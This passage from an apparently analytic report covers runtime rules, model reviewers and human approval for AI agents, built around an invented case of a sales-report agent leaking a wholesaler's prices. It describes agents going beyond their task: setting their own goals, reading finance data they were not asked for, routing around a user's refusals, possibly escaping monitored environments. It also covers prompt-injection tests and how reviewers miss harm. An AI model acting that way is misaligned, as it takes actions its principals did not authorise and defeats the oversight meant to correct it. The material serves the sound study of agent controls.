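This makes the risk budget a poor guide, although the engine can still block an action because it checks every step as it comes. A company could instead record the highest score among the actions the agent carried out, which would give the leaking run 0.81.

The scores also need to be linked to how often violations actually occur. A rating of 3 out of 4 for sensitivity does not mean that 75% of such emails break a rule. Kaptein and Khan, two of the paper's three authors, are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product implements the framework. The product treats the scores as measures of severity because nobody yet has enough records of real violations to turn them into probabilities. The paper is good evidence that a company can write a rule connecting the records to the email, but it reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many leaks such rules would prevent.

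### Microsoft's compositor

Schneider and colleagues built a program that combines the policies of all the tools an agent may use in one session. They call it a compositor. Each tool carries a policy with six parts, and the program always keeps the strictest value:

| Part of a tool's policy | Result for the whole session |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the data it handles: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | The highest level of any tool |
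| Whether its data must stay inside the company | Yes, if any tool requires it |
| Security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny | The strictest setting of each control |
| Network zones in which it may run | Only the zones that every tool shares |
| Maximum length of a session | The shortest maximum |
| Whether it sends data out, receives it or keeps it inside | The program checks whether any tool sends data out |

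This is the "most restrictive set" algorithm. The program runs it before the agent starts and refuses the session if the requirements conflict. For example, the catalogue's database tool handles Confidential data and allows sessions of up to 24 hours. The email tool handles Internal data, sends it outside and allows sessions of up to 48 hours. Together they would make a 24-hour session that can send Confidential data outside, and the program refuses any such session.

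Adding a tool never makes the result less strict, so a reviewer who has already approved a set of tools only has to consider what the new one adds. The program also checks the whole set at once, so it would catch the conflict described earlier among three tools whose network zones overlap only in pairs. According to Schneider and colleagues, zones are the only part of the policy that can cause such a hidden conflict. The other parts are maximums, minimums or yes-or-no settings, for which checking every pair is enough.

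A tool's policy describes the most sensitive data the tool is supposed to handle, but the agent may open only public files, or one that is more sensitive than anyone expected. So the program's second stage looks up the label of each file or record as the agent opens it. The session takes on the most sensitive label so far and keeps it until the end. In one example, an agent reads public documents, then product prices, then employees' salaries. The program lets it finish reading the salaries, but when it tries to upload a file to the cloud, the program blocks it and ends the session.

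This second stage might even have protected the café chain, whose prices a competitor's agent worked out from the order of web searches. The catalogue treats a web search as a way of sending data outside. If the wholesaler had labelled its customer records as data that must stay inside the company, the program would have blocked any search after the agent read them. The agent could still have searched before reading the records, but the order of those searches could not have revealed anything about the café chain.

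A broad rule against a familiar danger can therefore prevent a harm that nobody foresaw. This somewhat narrows the gap in existing law in practice, because fewer unforeseen harms would happen. Even if such a rule could have prevented the harm, a court would still ask whether harm of that kind was foreseeable before finding the wholesaler negligent towards the café chain.

### What a 79.2% block rate measures

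Schneider and colleagues tested the first stage on every pair and every set of three in their catalogue of 32 tools and 16 policies. In the default "clearance" mode, all tools in a session must have the same sensitivity level. The alternative "taint" mode allows different levels, as long as nothing above Public can reach a tool that sends data outside.

| Combination | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
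|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Sets of three policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Sets of three tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

These percentages are shares of possible combinations, and no agent was run to produce them. A combination that agents use every day counts the same as one they would never use. Nobody judged which combinations would have caused harm. In clearance mode, for example, the program refuses to combine a tool that reads the company's wiki with one that reads its confidential files, although neither can send anything outside the company.

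The figures also depend on the catalogue. It has two Restricted policies, six Confidential, five Internal and three Public, so 91 of the 120 pairs mix two levels, and clearance mode blocks them all. The other four blocked pairs involve email. If the 16 policies had been split evenly between two levels, 64 pairs (53%) would have mixed levels, and the same program would have had a lower block rate without being less safe.

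The email policy conflicts with all 15 others in both modes, which is the most important result for the wholesaler. The sales-report agent could not have started, so the program would have prevented the leak by stopping the report from being written. Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting long jobs into smaller sessions. The wholesaler could write the report in one session and send it in another, but the second would begin at the Public level, without the protection, unless somebody recorded how sensitive the report was and passed that label on.

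Schneider and colleagues defend strict blocking by arguing that a company can notice and correct a needless block, but nobody can undo a leak. This is a good reason to block in doubtful cases, but a weaker reason to accept a rule that stops most of an agent's work, because the people who need that work may switch the rule off.

### AgentSpec and Progent

Other researchers have run agents with and without their controls. One of the earliest of these controls is AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the agent must ask the user to confirm any bank transfer to someone who is not a family member. A similar rule could apply to payments above a chosen amount.

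Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, tested rules checked at every step on household-robot tasks, including dangerous ones such as pouring water over a laptop. With the rules, the agent carried out none of the dangerous tasks, compared with up to 79% in a category without them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

That is a small loss of work, but the researchers had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the same dangers. The result shows that an agent can obey a rule about a known danger, which is easier than finding the danger. When an OpenAI model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the scenarios, those rules caught about 71% of the dangerous cases.

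Progent is more flexible because it writes new rules for each task. A language model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls that the task needs, including details such as who may receive a message. Progent blocks everything else. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the list, and a separate program checks whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any that add permissions need approval, which a company can give case by case or in advance.

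Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Progent cut the attacks' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many useful tasks as before. In these tests, every request for new permissions was approved automatically. Such requests made up only 6% of changes to permissions, so a company could probably have a person review them.

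Progent would have helped less with the sales report. The task required reading customer records and emailing the mailing list, so a list of necessary actions would have included both. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, and the same limit applies to accidents. Progent might still have blocked access to the finance database, which the request gave no reason to use.

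### Plans that the agent cannot change

CaMeL goes further by fixing the plan before the agent reads any data. One language model turns the user's request into a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A second model reads the data but has no access to tools. The surrounding software tracks where each piece of data came from and can check rules about where it may go.

The wholesaler's planning model would have written something like "read the sales records, draft the report, email it to the list". The agent could not have decided to look up profit margins after seeing a drop in orders unless the plan already allowed for it. CaMeL therefore prevents most goal chaining, along with its benefits.

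Its rules about data are also more precise than a ban on sending email after reading prices. A company could forbid any email that contains data from the customer records unless every recipient has permission to read them. The wholesaler's agent could then have sent the harmless note about the next report, but not the report itself. Somebody would first have had to record who may read the prices, and the consultant was still on an old mailing list, which suggests that nobody kept such records up to date.

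According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while the agent completes about as many tasks as it does without CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in completed tasks when they divided the AgentDojo tasks among specialised agents and ran each with CaMeL. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 86.6% of the tasks without CaMeL and 73.2% with it. The older GPT-4.1 fell from 78.4% to 38.1%.

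The drop in performance also depends on the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lost about 7 percentage points on the AgentDojo tasks it was willing to attempt, but about 21 on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where GPT-5.5 lost only about 5.

Most of the lost tasks failed because they needed an extra step that became clear only after the agent had seen some data. Fixing the plan in advance also caused a new kind of error. In several runs, one agent could not find data for the machine or dates requested and returned data for something similar. The planning model never saw the reply, so the plan could continue with the wrong data.

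Protecting each agent separately did not fully protect the group, because text that one agent treated as data could reach the next as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell further, to 66.0%.

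The researchers set no rules about where data may go, because any choice of rules would have been arbitrary. Their figures therefore measure only the work lost by fixing the plan in advance. A company that also used CaMeL to control where its price data can go might lose more work.

### Giving the agent another way to finish

A blocked agent may have no way to complete its task. To avoid this, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. One of its rules, for an airline, requires every cancellation to come after a check on the same reservation showing that the passenger has not yet flown. If a plan leaves out the check, a program that proves properties of code rejects the plan and returns the reason, and the language model tries again.

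The agent may still depart from the plan, so a monitor also checks each tool call against the rules. When it blocks one, the agent can consult the plan for another way to continue. In 207 tasks from three standard test sets, agents using Soteria never broke the rules, while agents using the other methods tested complied at most 93% of the time. Soteria also completed 1.7 times as many tasks, on average, as the best of those methods.

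The monitor blocks any call that breaks the rules the researchers were scoring, so its perfect record is less impressive than it sounds. The number of completed tasks is more informative. It suggests that some of the work lost under earlier controls could have been completed safely if the agent had been given an alternative.

| Control | Test | Useful tasks completed, without and with the control | Effect on harmful or forbidden actions |
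|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household-robot tasks | 58.6% and 54.3% | From up to 79% of dangerous tasks in a category to none |
| Progent | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | About the same | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% |
| CaMeL on each agent | AgentDojo with several agents, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% and 73.2% | Successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, averaged over five models |
| CaMeL with separate channels | The same | 86.6% and 66.0% | Successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0%, averaged over five models |
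| Soteria | 207 tasks from three benchmarks | 1.7 times as many as the best other method | No broken rules |

The table can't show which control is best, since the tests, models and harms all differ. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that each such system comes with its own benchmark, and that most of the tests involve deliberate attacks. The sales report leaked without an attacker, and a control that stops strangers from giving an agent orders may do little to prevent harm from an agent that is trying to help the sales manager.

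A test can also fail to show a control's effect if the model resists the attacks without it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the AgentDojo test even without CaMeL, so for that model the test measured CaMeL's drawbacks but could not show any benefit. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine that remembers earlier steps, avoids this problem. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, then examines whether the rules would allow any harmful sequence of calls. On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, agents completed about as many with the engine as without it.

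### Labels, false alarms and harms without a rule

All these controls depend on people describing the company's data and rules correctly. If the wholesaler had rated its customer records 1 instead of 3, the data policy would have scored the report at 0.25 and the email would have gone out. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar point about Progent, whose guarantees depend heavily on people writing correct and complete policies.

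A small company might prefer to buy someone else's rules, but these can fit its work badly. In *ActGov* (2026), an agent with no rules completed 76.7% of a set of harmless tasks. It completed 60.0% with rules developed for tasks of that kind, and 10.0% with rules developed for a different benchmark.

General rules can also produce many false alarms. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied history-based rules to recorded agent runs. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), the generic rules in that study fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 is harmful, rules that catch it would also stop about 293 harmless ones.

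Whether leaving out such a rule is careless depends on how dangerous the agent is. The wholesaler's agent saves it £20,000 a year and, without precautions, causes an expected £30,000 of harm. Suppose a rule would prevent 90% of that harm but block a fifth of the useful work. It would prevent £27,000 of harm at a cost of £4,000 in lost savings, so a reasonable company would use it. If the agent caused only £3,000 of expected harm, the rule would prevent £2,700 of harm for the same £4,000, and a reasonable company might leave it out.

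A rule also works only on actions the monitor can observe. If an agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the monitor may record one action while the script sends a dozen messages. Kaptein and colleagues assume that the agent stays inside the environment the company controls, though they accept that an agent able to run code might get out. They also assume that the agent is not planning ways around the rules. The attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt both assumptions for the most capable agents.

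Some harms have no rule against them because nobody imagined them. Broad rules about confidential data cover many unexpected leaks, but they would not have helped the restaurant guest with the nut allergy, because that harm came from information the agents did not pass on. A rule requiring company X's agent to mention any allergy would have prevented it, but somebody would have had to think of the risk beforehand.

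### Who could have installed the rule?

A company can block an action only if its own software receives the action first. Some suppliers run the agent on their own servers and give customers only a log. Kaptein and colleagues explain that these customers can discover a violation afterwards but cannot prevent it. The missing rule is then more the developer's fault, although the wholesaler still chose to connect such an agent to its customer records.

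The tool provider may also be partly responsible. Schneider and colleagues propose that each tool's developer write its policy, because the developer knows best what the tool does with data. They note that developers have a reason to write permissive policies, so that their tools run smoothly. A central security team would therefore set minimum standards. When the program refuses a session, it records which tool's policy caused the refusal. If a leak happened because the email company had described its tool as internal-only, there would be a good case for making that company pay part of the loss.

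The date of the harm also matters. A court should not expect a company to have used a control before anyone offered it, or a five-person wholesaler to build one from a research paper. The court can expect the wholesaler to remove access that a task doesn't need and to use the settings its product already has. As suppliers build run-time rules into ordinary products, it will become harder to excuse a deployer that switches them off or a developer that leaves them out.

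### Trials that count harm and lost work

The best evidence would come from trials on companies' real work. A developer could randomly assign tasks to run with or without the rule checks, then count the harms and the completed tasks in each group. Counting allowed actions is a poor substitute for counting completed tasks because, as *AgentPolicyForge* notes, an agent may fail to finish a task even when nothing blocks its harmless actions.

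Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose an agent leaks something in one task out of 1,000, and a control halves that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 tasks with the control and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A wholesaler that gives its agent 200 tasks a year would take 470 years to collect that many. A developer with 10,000 such customers could do it in less than three weeks, if the customers agreed to take part and reported their leaks.

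An easier first step is to run a new rule without enforcing it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend this so that companies can see which actions the rule would stop before they enforce it. If staff then judged a sample of those actions, they could estimate how many were harmful and how much useful work the rule would have blocked. They would also need to examine some of the actions the rule let through to find the harms it missed.

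If a developer could have tested a control in these ways but chose not to, its argument that nobody knew whether the control worked will be weak.

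## Could a person or a second AI model have caught it?

Rule checks stop only actions that somebody has thought to forbid. Nobody at the wholesaler had written a rule about consultants who also work for competitors, but the sales manager might have noticed the consultant's name if the agent had requested approval before sending the report. A second AI model might have flagged that the report contained prices the manager never requested. How often such reviews catch problems helps show whether a company was careless to leave them out or to rely on them.

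### What an approval request involves

Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step that a policy can require, so the policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. One of their example policies, for high-risk agents, blocks any action that reaches outside the company unless the record of the run already contains a human approval. As written, that rule requires only one approval per run. If the sales manager had approved a visit to a competitor's price page, the agent could have sent the email an hour later without asking again. A safer rule would tie each approval to one action, including its recipients and attachments.

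According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve one action or grant permission for a whole session or longer. It can also be unclear what a refusal rules out. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

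A reviewer may also be able to correct the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product that offers both simple confirmation and a "return of control", in which a person can change the details before the action goes ahead. With return of control, the sales manager could have removed the consultant's address and sent the report to everyone else.

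None of this helps if the approval request doesn't show what the action will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, showing a command but not its effect on the user's files (some reports involved both). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The sales manager would have learned just as little from "Send report to mailing list?"

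### How often people catch a dangerous request

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells that reviewer and published the results to explain why it was making the reviewer the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. People may do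 better with their own files, but they would have to do far better to match the model.

Ordinary users were more selective in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of those seven. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21%.

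Fatigue is unlikely to explain these approvals, since there were only 18 requests. Some participants probably welcomed the extra help. If so, they really consented for themselves, but the sales manager could not consent for the customers whose prices leaked.

Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Setting these rules did not make them better reviewers. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

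People seem to give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many of those plans because of poor quality, not danger. A plan also cannot include a goal that the agent has not yet set itself, such as the price comparison in the sales report. Someone watching the run could have stepped in when that comparison began. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

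### Ten thousand requests a day

In this invented example, a company runs 200 agents, each making 50 approval requests a day. If a person spends one minute on each request, reviewing them all takes 200 × 50 = 10,000 minutes a day, or about 167 hours. The company would need 28 people, each reviewing for six hours a day. At eight seconds per request, the total falls to about 22 hours and four people could do it, but they would have little time to check who was on a mailing list.

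*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a failure reveals it. Asking a reviewer to check more actions may make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the 64% that looked riskiest reduced this to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review.

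Turan chose how quickly the reviewer tires, so the simulation shows that too many requests could do harm, but not how many would be too many for a real person. The practical advice is still sensible. If each of the 200 agents made one important request a day, one person could spend a full minute on each request and finish in three hours and 20 minutes. The company would need a reliable way to pick out the important requests, and many companies now use a model for that.

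### What a model reviewer sees and decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

The reviewer checks the action against more than 20 default rules, such as those against mass deletion or sending internal data outside. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. A request to "cancel my job", for instance, does not authorise the agent to cancel whichever job has the most similar name. A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reasons about those cases. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a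 safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

With both checks, the reviewer stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, which Anthropic counts as false alarms. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

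An independent test produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three products tasks such as deleting old files, sometimes without saying whose files. The products' AI reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far and blocked between 10% and 37% of the legitimate ones. Claude Code's reviewer approved the smallest share of actions that went too far, but it also blocked the largest share of legitimate ones.

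The test was deliberately hard. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added those limits to the requests, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26%. And when the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action that went too far. Much of the fault in such cases may therefore lie with whoever set the task without stating its limits, or with a product that did not prompt the user for them.

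A reviewer shown only the text of a command can also miss harm, because the same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, shows a model what changed, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. In tests that hid the harm inside an ordinary-looking tool, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Like other ways of undoing an agent's actions, it works better for changes to files than for sent emails.

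### When only one action in 1,000 is harmful

Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 daily requests are harmful and the other 9,990 are harmless. The table applies the published rates to this invented workload.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions that pass | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's model reviewer, at Anthropic's rates (17% missed, 0.4% false alarms) | 1.7 | 40 |
| The same product's reviewer, at the rates Yang and colleagues found (54% and 37%) | 5.4 | About 3,700 |
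| A person, at the rate in Anthropic's test (86.4% missed) | 8.6 | Not reported |

The rates come from different actions and different versions of the product, so the table is a rough guide. At Anthropic's rates, about five out of six blocked actions are harmless, because harmless actions are far more common. This is tolerable if the agent can usually find another route. A person could check all 48 blocked actions in under an hour, whereas checking every action would take 167 hours. But 1.7 missed harmful actions a day is about 425 over 250 working days, which is far too many if each one could be a leak costing £1.5 million.

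At the rates in the second row, the reviewer would stop more than a third of the company's harmless work and still let through over half of the harmful actions. Before relying on a model reviewer, a company therefore needs to know how the reviewer performs on tasks described as vaguely as the company's staff describe them.

### Should a model's judgment replace fixed rules?

A model can detect a harm that nobody listed. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent tried to grant full administrative control, and the reviewing model detected the mismatch. A model that checked whether each message between agents left out anything important might have caught the missing nut allergy without a rule about allergies.

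The main objection is that a model's verdict on the same action can vary. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 harmful actions to Claude Code's reviewer on three occasions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Yan found a similar problem with a model that labelled tools by what they could do. Over ten runs, the model changed its action labels for five of ten difficult tools, but for none of ten clear ones.

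A model whose verdicts vary is harder to audit than a deterministic rule. If the model approved the wholesaler's email on Friday but blocks it when an investigator tries again, the investigator cannot tell whether Friday's approval was a rare slip or a common failure. Running the same case 100 times would give an estimate of how often the model approves the email, if the developer had kept the same version of the model.

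This objection applies to people too, since nobody can rerun the sales manager's decision on a busy Friday afternoon. It is a good reason to use a simple rule instead of a model where the rule would do, but it gives little reason to prefer a tired person to a model. A fixed rule can also require a model to review every email before it leaves the company, and the log can record what the model saw, its verdict and its reasons. An auditor can then at least confirm that the review took place.

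### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is usually the one nearest to the accident, even if they had little control over the system.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to rely on a misleading reading from another one. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters, but newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

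Soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, that the car's own automatic braking was disabled, and that the driver failed to brake in time.

People near an accident are not always blamed for it. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, but the press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry.

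Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and her idea does not excuse everyone who works with a machine. The Uber driver's job, for example, was to watch the road. An approver who has ten minutes, a clear warning and the power to refuse can more fairly be blamed than one who faces the 60th vague request of the day.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law recognises part of this problem. Under article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

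- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An approval button does not satisfy the article if the person pressing it cannot understand the request. Kaptein and colleagues warn that sending every action to a human would comply with the article's wording but defeat its purpose. The word "effectively" in the article arguably rules this out already, though the article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may review.

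For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even with a second check, poor reviewers can miss most dangerous requests. If two reviewers each catch 13.6% of them and their mistakes are independent, together they catch only about 25%.

Article 14 would not have covered the wholesaler's sales report, because sales reporting is not a high-risk use. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 14 also does not establish who must compensate a victim when oversight fails.

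### When should a click shift responsibility?

Suppose the sales manager approved the email. Blaming the manager would be fair if the request listed the outside recipients, included a warning that the report contained negotiated prices, and was one of four that day, but not if it read only "Send report?" and was one of hundreds. The manager should also have had the authority to refuse without getting into trouble for delaying the report. If any of these conditions was missing, more of the blame belongs to whoever designed the request or set the workload.

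The manager's approval should make little difference to the customers' claim against the wholesaler, because the manager was acting for the wholesaler. It matters more in a dispute between the wholesaler and the developer. If the product gave a clear warning and the manager ignored it, the developer has a good argument that the wholesaler caused the loss. But the developer should not be able to rely on the approval if the product hid the recipients.

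Consumers have no employer to pay for their mistakes, so clicking "approve" could determine who bears the whole loss. A developer that knows users approve almost everything can foresee that some will approve something harmful. Anthropic's test makes it harder for any developer to claim that a permission request is a sufficient safeguard by itself.

Using a model as the reviewer shifts responsibility away from the user. Since August 2026, Claude Code has let a model make most approval decisions by default for new sessions on several of its plans. A user who never saw a request cannot have approved that action, although they may have chosen the setting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so a company that ignored this advice before a database deletion would share the blame.

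### Testing reviewers with planted requests

Measuring reviewers' error rates under realistic conditions would largely settle whether a person or a second AI model could have caught the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice them, and tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much.

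The company with 200 agents could plant 100 harmful requests among the 200,000 that its reviewers see in 20 working days, set up so that approving one has no real effect. If the reviewers caught half, the company would know their catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. It should also publish how many requests each person handled and how long they had for each, since a rate measured at ten requests a day is weak evidence of how well someone handling 500 would do. The company could measure a model reviewer's miss rate, and how much its verdicts vary, by giving it the same 100 requests several times.

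The results would also help a court judge an individual reviewer. If most people catch a planted request when they have a minute to read it, a reviewer who had a minute and missed a similar one was probably careless. If hardly anyone catches it in the eight seconds the company allows, the company is at fault for setting that pace.

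## Can the chain of decisions be reconstructed?

Whether the sales manager was careless to approve the email depends on what the approval request showed that Friday. Assigning fault to anyone requires this kind of evidence. A customer who blames the developer has to show what the model did, and a developer who blames the wholesaler has to show what the wholesaler allowed. Even under strict liability, someone has to show that the agent, not an employee, sent the prices.

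### What a record needs to contain

Kaptein and colleagues treat the audit trail as a by-product of checking every action. At each step, their policy engine can store the agent's identity, the path so far, the company's shared record, the proposed action, its score and the engine's response. The company also registers a hash, a short code calculated from the agent's definition. Any change to the definition changes the code, so an investigator can confirm which version ran. Haryanto would also link each action to the mandate that authorised it and the evidence supporting it.

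| Entry in the record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Whether anyone asked for the action |
| Each tool call, with its input and output | What the agent had read and what it did |
| The permission it relied on, and who granted it | Who made the action possible |
| The rule verdict, and the version of the rules | Whether a control failed or nobody had installed one |
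| The versions of the model and the agent | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Each handover between agents, with everything passed on | Which agent introduced a mistake and which repeated it |

Many logs record what the agents produced but not what they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using 220 failed runs with full records. An AI investigator with the full records identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it did so in only 17%.

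### A log of the leak

In this variation on the sales report, the wholesaler's report agent passes the finished report to a mailing agent from another company. The log also records the version of each agent, its model and the rules.

| Time | Who acted | Action and input | Output | Permission and rule verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Sales manager | "Prepare the quarterly sales report and send it out" | Task starts | Manager's account |
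| 14:01 | Report agent | Read customer records | Sales and negotiated prices; several large customers bought less | Sales data; allowed |
| 14:03 | Report agent | Read profit margins | Margins for large customers | Finance data, granted in March for budgeting; allowed |
| 14:05 | Report agent | Fetch competitors' prices | Six web pages | Web access; allowed |
| 14:09 | Report agent | Look up who received the last report | Quarterly list, 14 addresses | Email history; allowed |
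| 14:10 | Report agent to mailing agent | "Send the attached report to the quarterly list" | Accepted | Delegation; allowed |
| 14:11 | Mailing agent | Email the report to 14 addresses, including the consultant's | Delivered | Outside email; allowed, no rule on confidential data |

The manager never asked for a comparison with competitors, so the report agent set that goal itself. It could read the profit margins because the wholesaler had granted access for budgeting and never withdrawn it. The wholesaler had no rule covering confidential data in outside email, and its list was out of date. The report agent also didn't warn the mailing agent about the prices. Most of this evidence counts against the wholesaler, and some of it against the report agent's developer.

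If the 14:10 entry were deleted, investigators would still know which agent wrote the report and which one sent it. But they could not tell whether the report agent warned that the prices were confidential and the mailing agent ignored it, or whether there was no warning. They therefore could not determine which of the two developers was more at fault. The customers' claim against the wholesaler would hardly change, because both agents were working for it, but the wholesaler might be unable to recover anything from either developer.

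*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives a real example of a mistake at a handover between agents. A team of agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. Without the program's output in the log, nobody could have told whether the agent had misread a correct result or repeated a wrong one.

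### Replaying a rule and rerunning an agent

Rule verdicts are the easiest part of a record to check. The policies that Kaptein and colleagues propose are deterministic, so an auditor can replay them from the log. Under their data policy, the wholesaler's email would score 0.75 every time. A recorded score of 0.25 would mean somebody had altered the log or the rule, or that the software had a fault.

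Rerunning the agent is much less reliable. The model may choose a different tool even with the same prompt, the competitors' web pages may have changed, and the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model.

Exact replay can fail even without a language model. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved a test system at 24 points and restarted it from each. A fixed script chose the actions, but the system's tools failed at random. At every point, five restored copies behaved identically to one another, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved copies had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored copy matched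 the original.

Several reruns may therefore agree with one another but all differ from what happened. The task's final result was the same in every case, so an investigator who compared only results would have missed the differences. A deployer whose model runs on the developer's servers may also be unable to replay the run exactly.

### What happened and why

The log shows that the report agent opened the finance database after seeing the drop in sales, but not that it did so because of the drop. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished transcript.

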